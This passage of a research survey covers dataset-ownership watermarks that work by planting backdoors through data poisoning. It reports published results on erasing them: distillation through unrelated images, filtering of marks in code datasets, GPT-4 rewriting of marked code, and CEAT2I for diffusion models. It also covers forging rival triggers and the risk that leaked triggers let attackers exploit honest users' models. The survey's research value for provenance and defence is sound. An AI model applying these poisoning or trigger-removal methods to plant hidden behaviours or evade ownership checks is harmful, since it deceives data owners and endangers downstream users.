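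The proposition shows why spreading out the triggers helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a given mark will work. The model might place the triggers far from their anchors, and if δ reaches *R*, the result is uninformative. The anchors also might not lie near the voices people will enrol. Adding anchors to an existing set cannot reduce Cov, but regrouping the speakers into more clusters moves the old anchors, so the proof doesn't cover that case. In the experiments, though, using more groups raised the success rate.

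The chance of success also grows with the number of enrolled people. If *N* voices are independent, it is at least

1 − (1 − Cov(R − δ))ᴺ

On TIMIT, a collection of recordings from 630 speakers, CBW's success rate with one enrolled person was between 55% and 81% for the three models tested. With five, it was at least 98%. If each enrolled voice gave a trigger an independent 55.3% chance of being accepted by the weakest model, five voices would give 98.2%, close to the measured 98.3%. Enrolling more people also makes models that weren't trained on the marked data more likely to accept a trigger. With five people, they did so in up to 11.7% of attempts, so the owner still has to compare the triggers with ordinary recordings of people who aren't enrolled.

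Contrastive learning creates a similar problem for images. It trains an encoder, a network that turns images into features, without labels. The encoder learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and, in some versions, different features to different pictures. Other developers can then build classifiers on the encoder for tasks unknown to the dataset owner. The owner cannot attach a false label to the marked images, and the eventual classifier may not even have the class the owner had in mind.

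*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* retested six backdoor attacks that alter only the images and found most of them fragile. PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder depend heavily on knowing the later task, so they are unsuitable for planting a backdoor in the encoder itself. SSL-Backdoor had low success rates and was sensitive to image resolution. CTRL worked much better with some datasets and learning methods than with others. Only BLTO and Noisy Alignment carried over well to new datasets and methods.

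A backdoor can still leave a usable mark when its trigger seldom produces the intended class, because the trigger can still make the encoder's features for images of different subjects more similar. The study therefore measures how densely triggered images cluster compared with clean ones, instead of counting how often the trigger produces the intended class. With this test, four of the six attacks could serve as dataset marks, whether the owner saw the encoder's features, a later classifier's probabilities or only its labels.

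## Can someone who took the data erase the mark?

An owner's mark is a backdoor, so the methods that defenders use to repair backdoored models also help someone who trained on the data without permission. The infringer's task is easier in one way, because a defender wants the trigger to stop working, while an infringer only has to weaken it until the owner's test can't distinguish the model from an independent one.

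### Early removal results

The first results concerned stolen models. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, copied a marked model by sending it unlabelled images similar to its training data and training a new model on the outputs. The images didn't contain the trigger, so the new model had little chance to learn the marked response.

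They tried this on three marks: a text logo, a fixed noise pattern and the abstract images that Adi and colleagues introduced. On CIFAR-10, the marks' success rates fell from nearly 100% to 8.1%, 3.4% and 20%, respectively, where guessing would give about 10%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 3.7 percentage points. On MNIST, all three success rates fell below 10%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. Each attack needed only 20,000 to 30,000 queries.

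An attacker who has the model's parameters can modify the marked model directly instead of copying it. Shafieinejad and colleagues first trained the marked model with a penalty on large weights, which weakened the mark, and then fine-tuned it to recover the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this took 20 to 33 minutes to match the accuracy of the copied models, while copying took 158 to 244 minutes.

In these experiments, the owner and the attacker each had half of the training images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) objected in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* that someone with that much data could train their own model. The objection is only partly fair, because the attacker's only labels were the marked model's answers.

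Their own method, WILD, needs only a small part of the original training data. Most triggers cover part of an image, so the researchers covered random rectangles with noise and trained the model to give the covered and uncovered images similar features. With 20% of the training data, the mark's success rate fell from almost 100% to below 20%. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.3% on MNIST and 1.7% on CIFAR-10.

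Both studies concern someone who has a marked model but little labelled data. A person who took a marked dataset has plenty of labelled data but doesn't know which examples carry the mark. Most repair methods require a set of clean images, which this person may not have.

### Distillation through unrelated images

Zhu, Liang and colleagues argue in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that any usable ownership mark must be exclusive to the dataset, or the owner would accuse people who never used the data. It must also be subtle enough that ordinary inputs rarely activate it, or it would harm honest users and be easy to find.

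An infringer can turn these two requirements against the owner. They train a teacher model on the marked data, mark and all, and then train a student to copy the teacher's answers to unrelated images. If *t*(*x*) is the teacher's answer to an image *x*, *s*(*x*) is the student's, and *D* measures the difference between them, the student's training solves

minimise Σ D(s(x), t(x)), summed over the unrelated images x

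If the unrelated images don't contain the trigger, the student learns the task but gets almost no examples of the marked response. The student starts from scratch and needs no clean images of the original kind, so the infringer doesn't have to find the mark.

Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with existing removal methods on CIFAR-10, using ImageNet photographs as the unrelated images. BCU, like neural attention distillation, uses distillation to repair a model.

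| Removal method | BadNets: mark success | BadNets: clean accuracy | Narcissus: mark success | Narcissus: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 94.44% | 87.34% | 94.76% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.37% | 86.21% | 43.75% | 86.58% |
| I-BAU | 14.80% | 89.09% | 72.74% | 88.76% |
| Neural attention distillation | 3.11% | 89.86% | 75.41% | 91.04% |
| BCU | 1.56% | 92.75% | 61.72% | 92.33% |
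| Distillation through unrelated images | 1.36% | 93.46% | 4.59% | 94.37% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by eight points and left the BadNets mark almost intact. Both older distillation methods removed the BadNets mark but not the Narcissus one. This may be because the Narcissus trigger consists of features typical of the target class, which further training on ordinary images is unlikely to weaken.

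The researchers tested eleven ownership methods, including some that cause no misclassification and two that leave the data unaltered and look for signs of memorisation. None reached its detection threshold after distillation. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by less than one point for ten of the methods and by 1.55 points for the label-consistent mark, although the paper reports every loss as below 1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell by between 1 and 3.1 points, even though the researchers had removed every class that Tiny-ImageNet shared with the unrelated images.

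A further test with Narcissus on CIFAR-10 supports the explanation. The choice of images greatly affected how well the student learned the task, but the mark was weak in every case. When the unrelated images were traffic signs, the student's accuracy was 66.8% and the mark's success rate was 9.0%. With random ImageNet photographs, the figures were 91.6% and 7.9%. Photographs chosen for their resemblance to the CIFAR-10 classes gave the 94.4% and 4.6% in the table.

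Some trace of the mark can still reach the student. A teacher's probabilities contain information about the classes it did not predict, and distillation can give those classes more weight. When the researchers increased that weight, the Narcissus attack succeeded much more often, while accuracy hardly changed. Their method includes a separate step that suppresses this leak.

Distillation also lowers accuracy more when the data is unlike ordinary photographs. On a dataset of facial expressions, it cut the success of a BadNets mark from 99.95% to 2.19%, but accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.5%. On medical images of organs, mark success fell from 99.99% to 0.83% and accuracy from 95.3% to 90.6%. An infringer who took medical data to build an accurate model might not accept a loss of nearly five points.

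Zhu and colleagues counted a backdoor mark as erased if its success rate was below 30%, a standard that is lenient toward the infringer. On Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus still succeeded 12.3% of the time after distillation, though results varied widely between runs. Random guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. If independent models gave the target label 0.5% of the time, the chance of seeing it 12 or more times in 100 answers would be below 10⁻¹². If they gave it 10% of the time, which is possible with a Narcissus trigger, that chance would be about 30%, and the owner would have no case.

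### Marks that overlap with ordinary features

One way to resist removal is to tie the mark to the task, so that nobody can copy one without the other. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia et al., 2021) does this for trained models by adding a term to the training loss that makes the features of marked and ordinary examples more similar. The network then uses many of the same neurons for both, so a copy of the model tends to inherit the mark, and removing the mark hurts performance on the task.

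A dataset owner doesn't control the training and can only choose examples that might have a similar effect. Narcissus shows that examples with a class-like trigger can defeat several removal methods.

Zhu and colleagues tested a stronger version, a backdoor designed to pass from teacher to student during distillation. They let the owner control the teacher's training and optimise the trigger along with it, which is an unrealistic advantage. A setting called μ limits how much the trigger can change the image, and smaller values allow larger changes. The table shows the share of triggered images that each model assigned to the target class.

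| μ | Teacher | Student | Independent model | Student minus independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.00% | 94.42% | 92.89% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100.00% | 78.48% | 71.74% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 12.88% | 14.21% | 10.01% | 4.2 |

With the strongest trigger, the student scored 94.42%, but the independent model scored almost as high, at 92.89%. The trigger had become an adversarial perturbation, a change that fools networks whether or not anyone has trained them to respond to it. It worked on the student because it worked on almost any model, so it no longer identified the dataset.

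The owner's evidence is the gap between the student and independent models, which a stronger trigger doesn't necessarily widen. At μ = 0.1, the owner would need about 760 queries for a gap of 1.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. At μ = 1, about 120 would be enough, even though the mark succeeded less often. Neither calculation accounts for differences between independent models. The comparison appears to use only one independent model, since the clean accuracy given for it is the same in all three tests.

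The owner could instead choose a trigger that the infringer's unrelated images already contain. In another experiment, the owner knew which image collection the infringer would use and added 500 photographs of tench, a kind of fish, to CIFAR-10, labelled "airplane". An existing method for selecting distillation images picked 254 tench photographs from that collection, and the student then labelled 70.2% of tench as airplanes. The selection method of Zhu and colleagues picked fewer than ten, and the rate fell to 17.4%.

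This kind of mark can pass to a student model without relying on a pattern that fools every network. But the owner has to guess which images the infringer will use, and 500 fish labelled "airplane" are easy to notice in a dataset that has no fish.

### Attacks on the data, the training and the answers

*DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods of detecting a dataset's use against 17 evasion attacks other than distillation. These attacks alter the data before training, the training itself or the finished model's answers. None of the nine methods withstood all 17.

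The table compares the false-label mark from *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* with Domain Watermark on CIFAR-10. Domain Watermark teaches the model to classify certain difficult images correctly rather than causing errors, so its success rate is the share of those images the model gets right.

| Attack | False-label mark: success | False-label mark: clean accuracy | Domain Watermark: success | Domain Watermark: clean accuracy |
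|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 86.6% | 67.2% | 86.9% |
| Cleaning the training images with a neural network | 16.4% | 83.4% | 4.9% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial training | 100.0% | 82.3% | 1.2% | 83.9% |
| Rejecting unusual queries | 1.8% | 85.7% | 62.4% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs, left the false-label mark intact but almost eliminated Domain Watermark. An outlier detector that rejected unusual queries blocked nearly all of the false-label mark's test queries but let most of Domain Watermark's through. The false-label backdoor was still in the model. Across the benchmark, marks with false labels held up best when the infringer changed the training.

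Some apparent evasions result more from the owner's choice of test than from the attack. When the model averaged its answers over several noisy copies of each input, the false-label mark's success rate stayed at 100%, but the p-value of the owner's test rose to 1. Counting target labels would presumably still have revealed the mark.

Most of the attacks on a finished model's answers added little computing time. Attacks during training multiplied computing time by between 1.5 and 13.6, and replacing the dataset with synthetic images multiplied it by about 65. An infringer could therefore try the faster attacks first, but without the owner's trigger they can't easily check whether an attack has worked.

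Shao and colleagues also tested a transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and two of the marks failed without any attack. Domain Watermark had a success rate of zero, and a clean-label mark reached 20%, below the benchmark's threshold of 25%. The owner had prepared the marks using a different type of network.

The benchmark also includes five forgery attacks that make an independent model appear to have been trained on a dataset. A forger with access to the model's parameters raised the success rate of a false-label mark from 10.0% to as much as 98.4%. With queries alone, the highest rate was 35.1%. ZeroMark, a test that examines inputs near the boundary between two classes, resisted all but one of the forgeries.

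### Marks in code

Someone who can find the marked examples can delete them before training, so they don't need to repair a model afterwards. Earlier code marks pair a trigger with a target, such as one way of creating an empty list and one way of writing a loop's range. A model learns the link only if the two occur together often enough, and *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses that frequency to find the mark.

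Their filter replaces particular names, numbers and strings with general placeholders, so that many variants of a pattern count as one. It then scores each pair of patterns as

z = (n − μ) / σ

where *n* is the number of code samples that contain both patterns, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts for comparable pairs. A very high score suggests a mark, unless the pair is also common in ordinary code, as "numpy" and "np" are in Python.

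DeCoMa found every marked sample in 14 test scenarios. For code completion, spectral signatures found an average of only 6%, because these marks barely change a network's features. DeCoMa wrongly flagged an average of 37% of the clean samples in its main comparison. Discarding them did little harm to models trained on the rest, but losing that many might do more harm with a smaller dataset.

The results at low marking rates show why it is difficult to hide a mark of this kind by using it less. Xiao and colleagues varied the rate of one mark in Java code:

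| Share of dataset marked | Marked samples found | Owner's p-value without the filter | Owner's p-value with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 84% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 62% | 0.41 | 0.65 |

At a marking rate of 0.1%, the filter missed more than a third of the marked samples, but the owner's test failed even when nobody had removed anything. The mark became harder to find at about the same marking rate at which the model stopped learning it. That boundary is uncertain, because at 0.1% the test did detect the mark in a model trained after a weaker filter had removed some of the data.

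At the other extreme, when the owner marked every sample, DeCoMa removed the whole dataset and left the infringer with nothing to train on. The infringer would have to rewrite the code instead. In a test on 50 samples of each mark, GPT-4 removed the mark from at least 90% of them, taking about 36 seconds per sample. At that speed, rewriting 450,000 samples one at a time would take over six months, but parallel requests or a faster model would shorten this considerably.

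*PuzzleMark* was a response to DeCoMa. Its joined variable names differ from one function to the next, so no single pair becomes unusually common. It also more carefully chooses which functions to mark. The study found that DeCoMa flagged more than 60% of the functions used by an earlier method, CodeMark, even before they were marked. These functions tended to be long and complex, and a long function contains more pairs that might look suspicious. DeCoMa's perfect detection rate was therefore partly due to CodeMark's choice of functions.

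*PuzzleMark* marked simpler functions, which reduced the share of marked samples that four detectors found to an average of at most 30.4%. DeCoMa wrongly flags about the same share of clean code, so detection at this level may be little better than chance. Human reviewers found the new marks about as hard to notice as CodeMark's.

### Marks in text-to-image models

The owner of a dataset of captioned pictures can mark it by adding a trigger word to some captions and changing the matching pictures. When a prompt contains that word, a text-to-image model fine-tuned on the data produces a chosen image, such as Hello Kitty, or adds a small patch to the corner of the picture.

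*Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called CEAT2I against four such marks on three datasets, with 20% of the examples marked. Much like HARVEY for image classifiers, CEAT2I relies on the model learning marked examples unusually quickly. Early in fine-tuning, the model's internal features change more for marked examples than for others. CEAT2I uses this difference to find the marked examples, then finds the trigger word and edits the model so that the word has almost no effect.

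The table gives the average success rate of the four marks. T2IShield is an earlier defence that looks for unusual patterns in how the model connects words to parts of the picture.

| Dataset | No attack | Neural attention distillation | T2IShield | CEAT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokemon | 92.4% | 46.3% | 14.1% | 3.0% |
| Ossaili | 98.4% | 93.9% | 11.2% | 1.3% |
| Pranked03 | 96.2% | 57.2% | 12.1% | 1.4% |

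CEAT2I lowered average similarity between generated and reference pictures by at most 0.6 percentage points. It identified marked examples with at least 95% accuracy in every test. A method that instead identified them by their low loss, as some defences for image classifiers do, reached at most 38%.

A smaller target image gave some protection against T2IShield. On the Pokemon dataset, T2IShield reduced the success rate of a whole-picture mark to 7.6% but left a corner patch at 25.8%, because the patch had less effect on the patterns T2IShield examines. CEAT2I left little difference between the two, with rates of 3.2% and 4.6%.

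Gao and colleagues also considered an owner who knows about the attack and searches for a four-token trigger that changes the model's features as little as possible during fine-tuning. The mark succeeded 97.8% of the time without an attack and 3.4% of the time after CEAT2I. The researchers suggest that the owner had tuned the trigger to their own copy of the model, and that its advantage didn't carry over to the infringer's copy.

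The lowest marking rate in these experiments was 10%, a far larger share of the data than most owners would want to alter. At that rate, the marks succeeded 82.8% of the time before the attack and 3.0% after it. A much rarer mark might change the features too little for CEAT2I to find it, provided the model still learned it.

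## Does the owner's mark harm people who use the data honestly?

Someone who uses the data with permission may not know it is marked, whereas an infringer has a motive to erase the mark. The honest user's model learns the same backdoor as an infringer's, and anyone who discovers the trigger can use it to attack that model. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to marks with a single target label in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, and *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats it.

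The trigger may not stay secret, because anyone can search a public dataset for marked examples, and whoever runs a model the owner tests can record the owner's queries. The harm a leaked trigger could do depends on the task. X-Mark, for example, teaches a model to answer "No Finding" when a chest X-ray carries the mark. Kulkarni and colleagues intend the marked scans for release to legitimate users, so a hospital that trained a model on them could miss disease in any scan that someone had marked.

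The harm from a backdoor is separate from a loss of clean accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a BadNets mark lowered clean accuracy by only one point and worked on every triggered image, while a mark based on Sleeper Agent lowered it by over six points and worked on only 70.6% of triggered images. Lower accuracy affects honest users whenever they use the model, whereas a backdoor doesn't harm them until someone exploits it.

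### Shortcuts that an attacker can find

An attacker may not need the owner's exact trigger. Zhu, Liang and colleagues, in *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024), tested marks that companies put in their own models to recognise stolen copies. They searched each model for one pattern of at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, that would cause errors on as many images as possible. In a second attack, they designed a separate change of at most 50 pixels for each image. The table gives the share of Imagenette images on which each attack succeeded.

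| Model | Clean accuracy | One pattern for all images | Separate change for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Entangled watermark | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Margin-based | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |

The single pattern worked about 34 times as often on the model with the entangled watermark as on the unmarked one. MEA-Defender avoids a fixed trigger by combining pictures from two classes in its marked images, but its model was nearly as easy to fool. The margin-based mark, which uses random false labels, did the least damage, partly because its training includes a defence against small changes. The marked model was still easier to fool than an unmarked model that Zhu and colleagues gave a similar defence.

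Clean accuracy can stay high even when a model fails badly on one class. Zhu and colleagues built a deliberately crude mark by relabelling images of one CIFAR-100 class as another and training a model on them very often. In the extreme case, the model misclassified every image of that class, but its overall accuracy fell by only about 1% because the other 99 classes were unaffected.

These results concern marks added by model owners, who control the training. Dataset marks may create weaker shortcuts because dataset owners lack that control, but the mechanism is the same. Neural Cleanse can often reconstruct a BadNets trigger from a finished model, and an attacker could run the same search on an honest user's model.

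### Are scattered errors harmless?

Li and colleagues proposed an untargeted mark, whose trigger causes errors but doesn't push the model toward one chosen label. In its simplest form, the owner adds the trigger to some images and gives each a random label. The model then learns that an image with the trigger can belong to any class.

They describe how scattered the predictions are with two measures, both based on entropy, *H*, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The sample-wise measure is the average entropy of the predictions for individual images:

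D_s = (1/N) Σᵢ H(f(xᵢ))

The class-wise measure first averages the predictions for all images of each true class, then takes the entropy:

D_c = Σⱼ (Nⱼ/N) H(f̄ⱼ)

Here *f̄ⱼ* is the average prediction for class *j*, which has *Nⱼ* of the *N* images. Suppose a model classifies three frog images with the trigger as a truck, a ship and a cat, each with probability 1. The sample-wise measure is zero because each prediction is certain, but the class-wise measure is high because the frogs receive different labels. If the model instead spreads its probability across many classes for every frog, both measures are high.

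The entropy of averaged predictions is never lower than the average of their individual entropies, so *D_c* is at least as large as *D_s*. An owner can therefore push up both by raising *D_s*, which is easier to estimate from a small batch of images. Li and colleagues do this in a version of the watermark with correct labels, optimising small changes to the training images so that the trained model will misclassify triggered images with high-entropy predictions.

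On CIFAR-10, the random-label version caused errors on 92.3% of triggered images, with clean accuracy of 90.6%. The entropy of its predicted labels within each true class averaged 2.25, compared with zero for BadNets. An even spread over ten classes would give 2.30 if the paper uses natural logarithms. The clean-label version had clean accuracy of 87.0% and an average entropy of only 1.26, not far above the 1.01 of Sleeper Agent, which has a single target label.

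To test ownership, the owner checks whether the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label by more than 0.25. For models trained on marked CIFAR-10 data, the p-values were about 10⁻³⁶ when the marked images had random labels and 10⁻¹⁴ when they kept their correct ones. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the p-values were 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.003, respectively.

Scattering the errors limits what an attacker can do. An attacker can no longer rely on the trigger to make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, but can still use it to make the car miss the stop sign. In a task with two classes, such as "finding" and "no finding", each input has only one wrong answer, so scattering offers little protection.

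Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Domain Watermark* that no backdoor mark can be harmless, because the owner's evidence consists of errors. They define a mark's harmful degree as the share of test images carrying the mark that the model misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, the harmful degree of the untargeted mark was 0.85 for the random-label version and 0.89 for the clean-label version, compared with 1.00 for BadNets. This measure counts every error equally, so the untargeted mark's score is no lower for making the wrong answer unpredictable.

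### Correct answers and hidden directions

Guo and colleagues' alternative is a mark that improves a model's accuracy on certain images. They train a generator to restyle images so that an ordinary classifier usually fails to recognise the object, even though its true label stays the same. They then slightly alter some training images, without changing the labels, so that a model trained on them can classify the restyled images correctly. An added term discourages the model from improving on other unfamiliar styles, because that would make the mark less distinctive.

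With 10% of CIFAR-10 marked, the model classified 90.5% of restyled images correctly, compared with 13% for an independent model. The harmful degree was 0.10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rate was only 58.1%, compared with 6% for an independent model. The p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁴ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁶ on Tiny-ImageNet. Guo and colleagues explain that the model's general ability limits how well it can classify the restyled images. The Tiny-ImageNet model classified only 59.1% of ordinary images correctly, so it could hardly do much better on difficult ones.

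Radioactive data, an earlier method, leaves its evidence in the model's parameters. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, choose a random direction *u* in feature space for each class. They change the pixels of some images slightly so that their features move along *u*, and keep the labels correct. A classifier trained on these images has a weight vector *w* for each class that leans slightly towards *u*. The owner measures the lean with the cosine

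c = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

If the model never saw the marked images, *w* doesn't depend on *u*, so in a space of *d* features the cosine between them has mean zero and variance 1/*d*. With 512 features, its standard deviation is about 0.044, and a cosine of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance. The owner computes a p-value from the cosine for each class, then combines the p-values. Because a new network's features are arranged differently, before computing the cosines the owner uses ordinary images to fit a linear map between its features and those of the network used to make the marks.

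Marking 1% of ImageNet changed the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with random crops by no more than 0.1 points, and the test for the mark gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. With centre crops, the p-value was about 0.22, so the test did not detect the mark. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that random crops help because they give the network many different views that are all shifted in the same direction.

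The main drawback is that the owner needs access to the model's weights to inspect them directly. A test based only on the model's losses required about 20% of the images to carry the mark. The owner can also query the suspect model for probabilities, train a copy on them and inspect the copy's weights. This worked with 2% of the images marked, giving a p-value of about 0.0009, but it takes many queries.

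Radioactive data doesn't train a model to give a chosen wrong answer, but it may not be entirely safe. Sablayrolles and colleagues note that the secret direction resembles a backdoor trigger. Someone who learned it might be able to push other images towards the marked class. They also expect that analysing the features would probably reveal the direction, and they claim robustness only against people who aren't looking for the mark.

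### Confidence instead of labels

*EntropyMark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the model more confident on triggered images without changing its predicted label. The owner then tests whether the trigger lowers the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The model should still classify a stop sign with the trigger as a stop sign, so an attacker gains little from the trigger.

The evidence is much weaker than for an ordinary backdoor. In the supplement to *EntropyMark*, the p-value for a marked CIFAR-10 model is 0.0017 in the standard setting. It rises to 0.21 with a smaller trigger, 0.17 with centre crops, 0.49 with random crops and 0.33 when the developer discourages overconfidence during training. The supplement calls all four tests effective because independent models had higher p-values, but none of the four results is significant at the usual 5% level.

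EntropyMark also lowers clean accuracy. The marked CIFAR-10 model reached 87.8%, about five points below the unmarked accuracy implied by the supplement's adaptive-training test. If the trigger stays secret, an honest user might reasonably prefer a BadNets mark that lowers accuracy by one point.

### Data taggants: secret keys outside the data

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi, 2025) confines the planned answers to images that an honest user would never submit. The owner creates several secret keys, each pairing an image of random pixels with a random label. The key images are out-of-distribution, meaning that they look nothing like the data. The owner keeps the keys unpublished and slightly alters ordinary images that already have the keys' labels. As in Sleeper Agent, the changes make a training step on those images resemble a step on the keys.

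To test a suspect, the owner submits the key images and counts how many of the secret labels appear among the model's *k* likeliest classes. If there are *C* classes and *K* keys, the p-value for *h* hits is

p = Σ C(K, z) (k/C)ᶻ (1 − k/C)ᴷ⁻ᶻ, summed over z from h to K

where *C*(*K*, *z*) is the number of ways to choose *z* keys. An independent model may favour certain classes when it sees random pixels, but it cannot know which labels the owner drew. Each key therefore has a *k*/*C* chance of a hit, whatever the model's design. This is the paper's statistical certificate. It limits false positives without a comparison against independent models, much like the secret word pairs of Huang and colleagues.

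The main experiment used ten keys and ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. A key counted as a hit if its label was among the model's ten most likely classes. For an independent model, each key had a 1% chance of a hit, so the chance of at least one hit was 9.6% and the chance of at least two was 0.4%. However, Bouaziz and colleagues drew 20 keys and kept the ten that were easiest to plant, which may favour labels that networks already tend to give. Such selection could raise the chance of two or more hits to at most 1.7%.

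The mark altered 0.1% of the images, or about 1,280. Clean accuracy was 64.2% both with and without the mark, and marked models produced a hit on 87.5% of the keys on average. The paper reports a combined p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ for four models. For a single suspect, eight hits out of ten would give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still very strong evidence. The owner's test detected neither BadNets nor Sleeper Agent marks at the same marking rate, so the safer mark also gave the stronger signal here.

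The signal depends on what the model returns and how the developer trained it:

- If the model returns only its top label, an average of one key in ten gave a hit, for a p-value of about 0.01.
- When the owner prepared the mark with simpler image alterations than the developer used in training, the top-ten hit rate fell to 32.5%.
- When the type of network also differed, it was usually between 7.5% and 15%. One hit in ten gives a p-value of 0.096, which isn't enough for one suspect model.
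- When the owner held only half of the classes and the developer trained on all of ImageNet, the hit rate was 62.5%.

The certificate is also weaker for tasks with few classes. In a two-class task, an independent model has a 50% chance of getting each key right, so even ten correct answers out of ten give a p-value of about 0.001. Because the test queries are random pixels, a model's operator could easily recognise and reject them.

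Whether taggants avoid all harm remains uncertain. Bouaziz and colleagues argue that a model has no natural behaviour on random pixels, so teaching it a planned answer for them shouldn't cause errors elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues, however, argue that memorising even random labels creates shortcuts. The taggant experiments measured harm by clean accuracy, but Zhu and colleagues could easily fool some marked models whose clean accuracy had barely changed.

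### What safer marks cost

| Mark | Marked model's response | What the owner needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted backdoor | Scattered errors on triggered images | Probabilities | An attacker can still cause errors |
| Radioactive data | Class weights that lean in secret directions | Parameters, or probabilities to train a copy | Weak evidence from a simple query test |
| Domain watermark | Correct answers on restyled images | Probabilities | Weaker signal on harder tasks |
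| EntropyMark | Greater confidence in the same label | Probabilities | Weak evidence and lower clean accuracy |
| Data taggants | Secret labels on random pixels | Top ten labels, preferably | Weak signal across different types of network |

A safer mark can also be easier to remove. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the domain watermark but left a false-label backdoor intact. Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on model marks, which often survive copying because the original model also misclassifies ordinary images similar to the marked ones, and the copy learns those errors. When they removed misclassified images from the queries used for copying, MEA-Defender's mark success rate in the copy fell from 87.8% to 30.4%. The same errors can help an attacker fool the model.

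A mark can be durable without causing such errors. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to recognise realistic generated images that ordinary classifiers get wrong. On CIFAR-10, this mark's success rate in a copied model was 88.0%, after subtracting accuracy on similar unmarked images. On Imagenette, the single-pattern attack fooled the marked model only 2.5% of the time, almost the same rate as for a model without the mark. However, the method also involves training the whole model so that copies learn from it more faithfully, and a dataset owner has no control over how the model is trained.

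## How far can a positive test be trusted as proof?

Statistically, a positive test shows only that a model responds to the owner's trigger. The owner usually wants to conclude that someone trained the model on the dataset, and a dispute may also depend on whether the accuser owns the dataset. Both claims need further evidence.

The original protocol of Li and colleagues infers that a model was trained on the dataset if the model contains the specific backdoor. This inference holds only if nothing else could have caused the model's response to the trigger. Models that were not trained on the dataset may respond to a trigger that resembles the target class, as with X-Mark, or to one that a forger has designed, as in DATABench. Two datasets might also carry the same simple mark, such as a white square with the label "airplane".

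The owner's choice of margin also affects how far a positive test can be trusted. In tests of the clean-label untargeted mark on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that with a margin below 0.15, the test gave a positive result for a trigger that was not in the training data. They attribute this to the untargeted design. A model that has learned to make scattered errors may also make them on other unfamiliar patterns.

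A positive test does not prove who owns the dataset. Suppose someone downloads CIFAR-10, puts a trigger on 500 images and republishes the dataset under their own name. Models trained on that copy will respond to the trigger, although the person who added it took none of the photographs. Proof that a model was trained on a dataset also doesn't show how the developer got the data or whether a licence allowed its use. *DWBench* mentions several lawsuits over training data, including a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors, as a reason to want better tests. It does not present them as cases in which anyone relied on such a test.

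### Forged triggers

*Forging the Unforgeable* shows how an accused developer could muddy the question of ownership. The developer finds a different trigger that activates the same backdoor, then presents it as a rival watermark. They learn about the owner's mark only from the accusation, and then take four steps:

1. Search the published dataset for marked images, using a filter that looks for unusual fine detail. On CIFAR-10, the filter was 90.2% accurate for BadNets marks and at least 99.1% accurate for the other five marking methods.
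2. Give those images to the accused model to find out the target label.
3. Train a clean model on the rest of the dataset.
4. Train a small generator to turn random noise into a new trigger that affects both models as the original does.

The generator's loss has one term for each model. The accused model's term is low when the forged trigger produces the target label. The clean model's term is low when that model still recognises the object, which prevents the forged trigger from becoming a pattern that fools every network. The clean-model term sometimes also made the forgery work better. For two marks on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 network, adding it raised the forged trigger's success rate from 16.5% to 100% for one mark and from 45.3% to 97% for the other.

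The experiments covered six marking methods, each at a marking rate of 10%: BadNets, Blended, a nearly invisible mark, a blended natural image, and two "Trojan" triggers optimised to activate particular neurons. They used ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 and a 100,000-image subset of ImageNet. In the test on probabilities, both the original and the forged triggers gave p-values far below 0.05 on the accused models and 1 on clean models. The table shows some results for accused models.

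| Mark | Dataset and network | Original trigger | Forged trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, corner block | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷³ |
| BadNets, line | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 5 × 10⁻⁹² | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| Blended, line | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹²¹ |
| Trojan, square | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹³⁰ |

Some of the forged triggers' p-values are larger than the originals', although the abstract describes their significance as equal or superior. The difference hardly matters because all of these p-values are so small. The test that uses only labels was less reliable for both original and forged triggers. For one Blended mark on ImageNet, both triggers had a p-value of 1.

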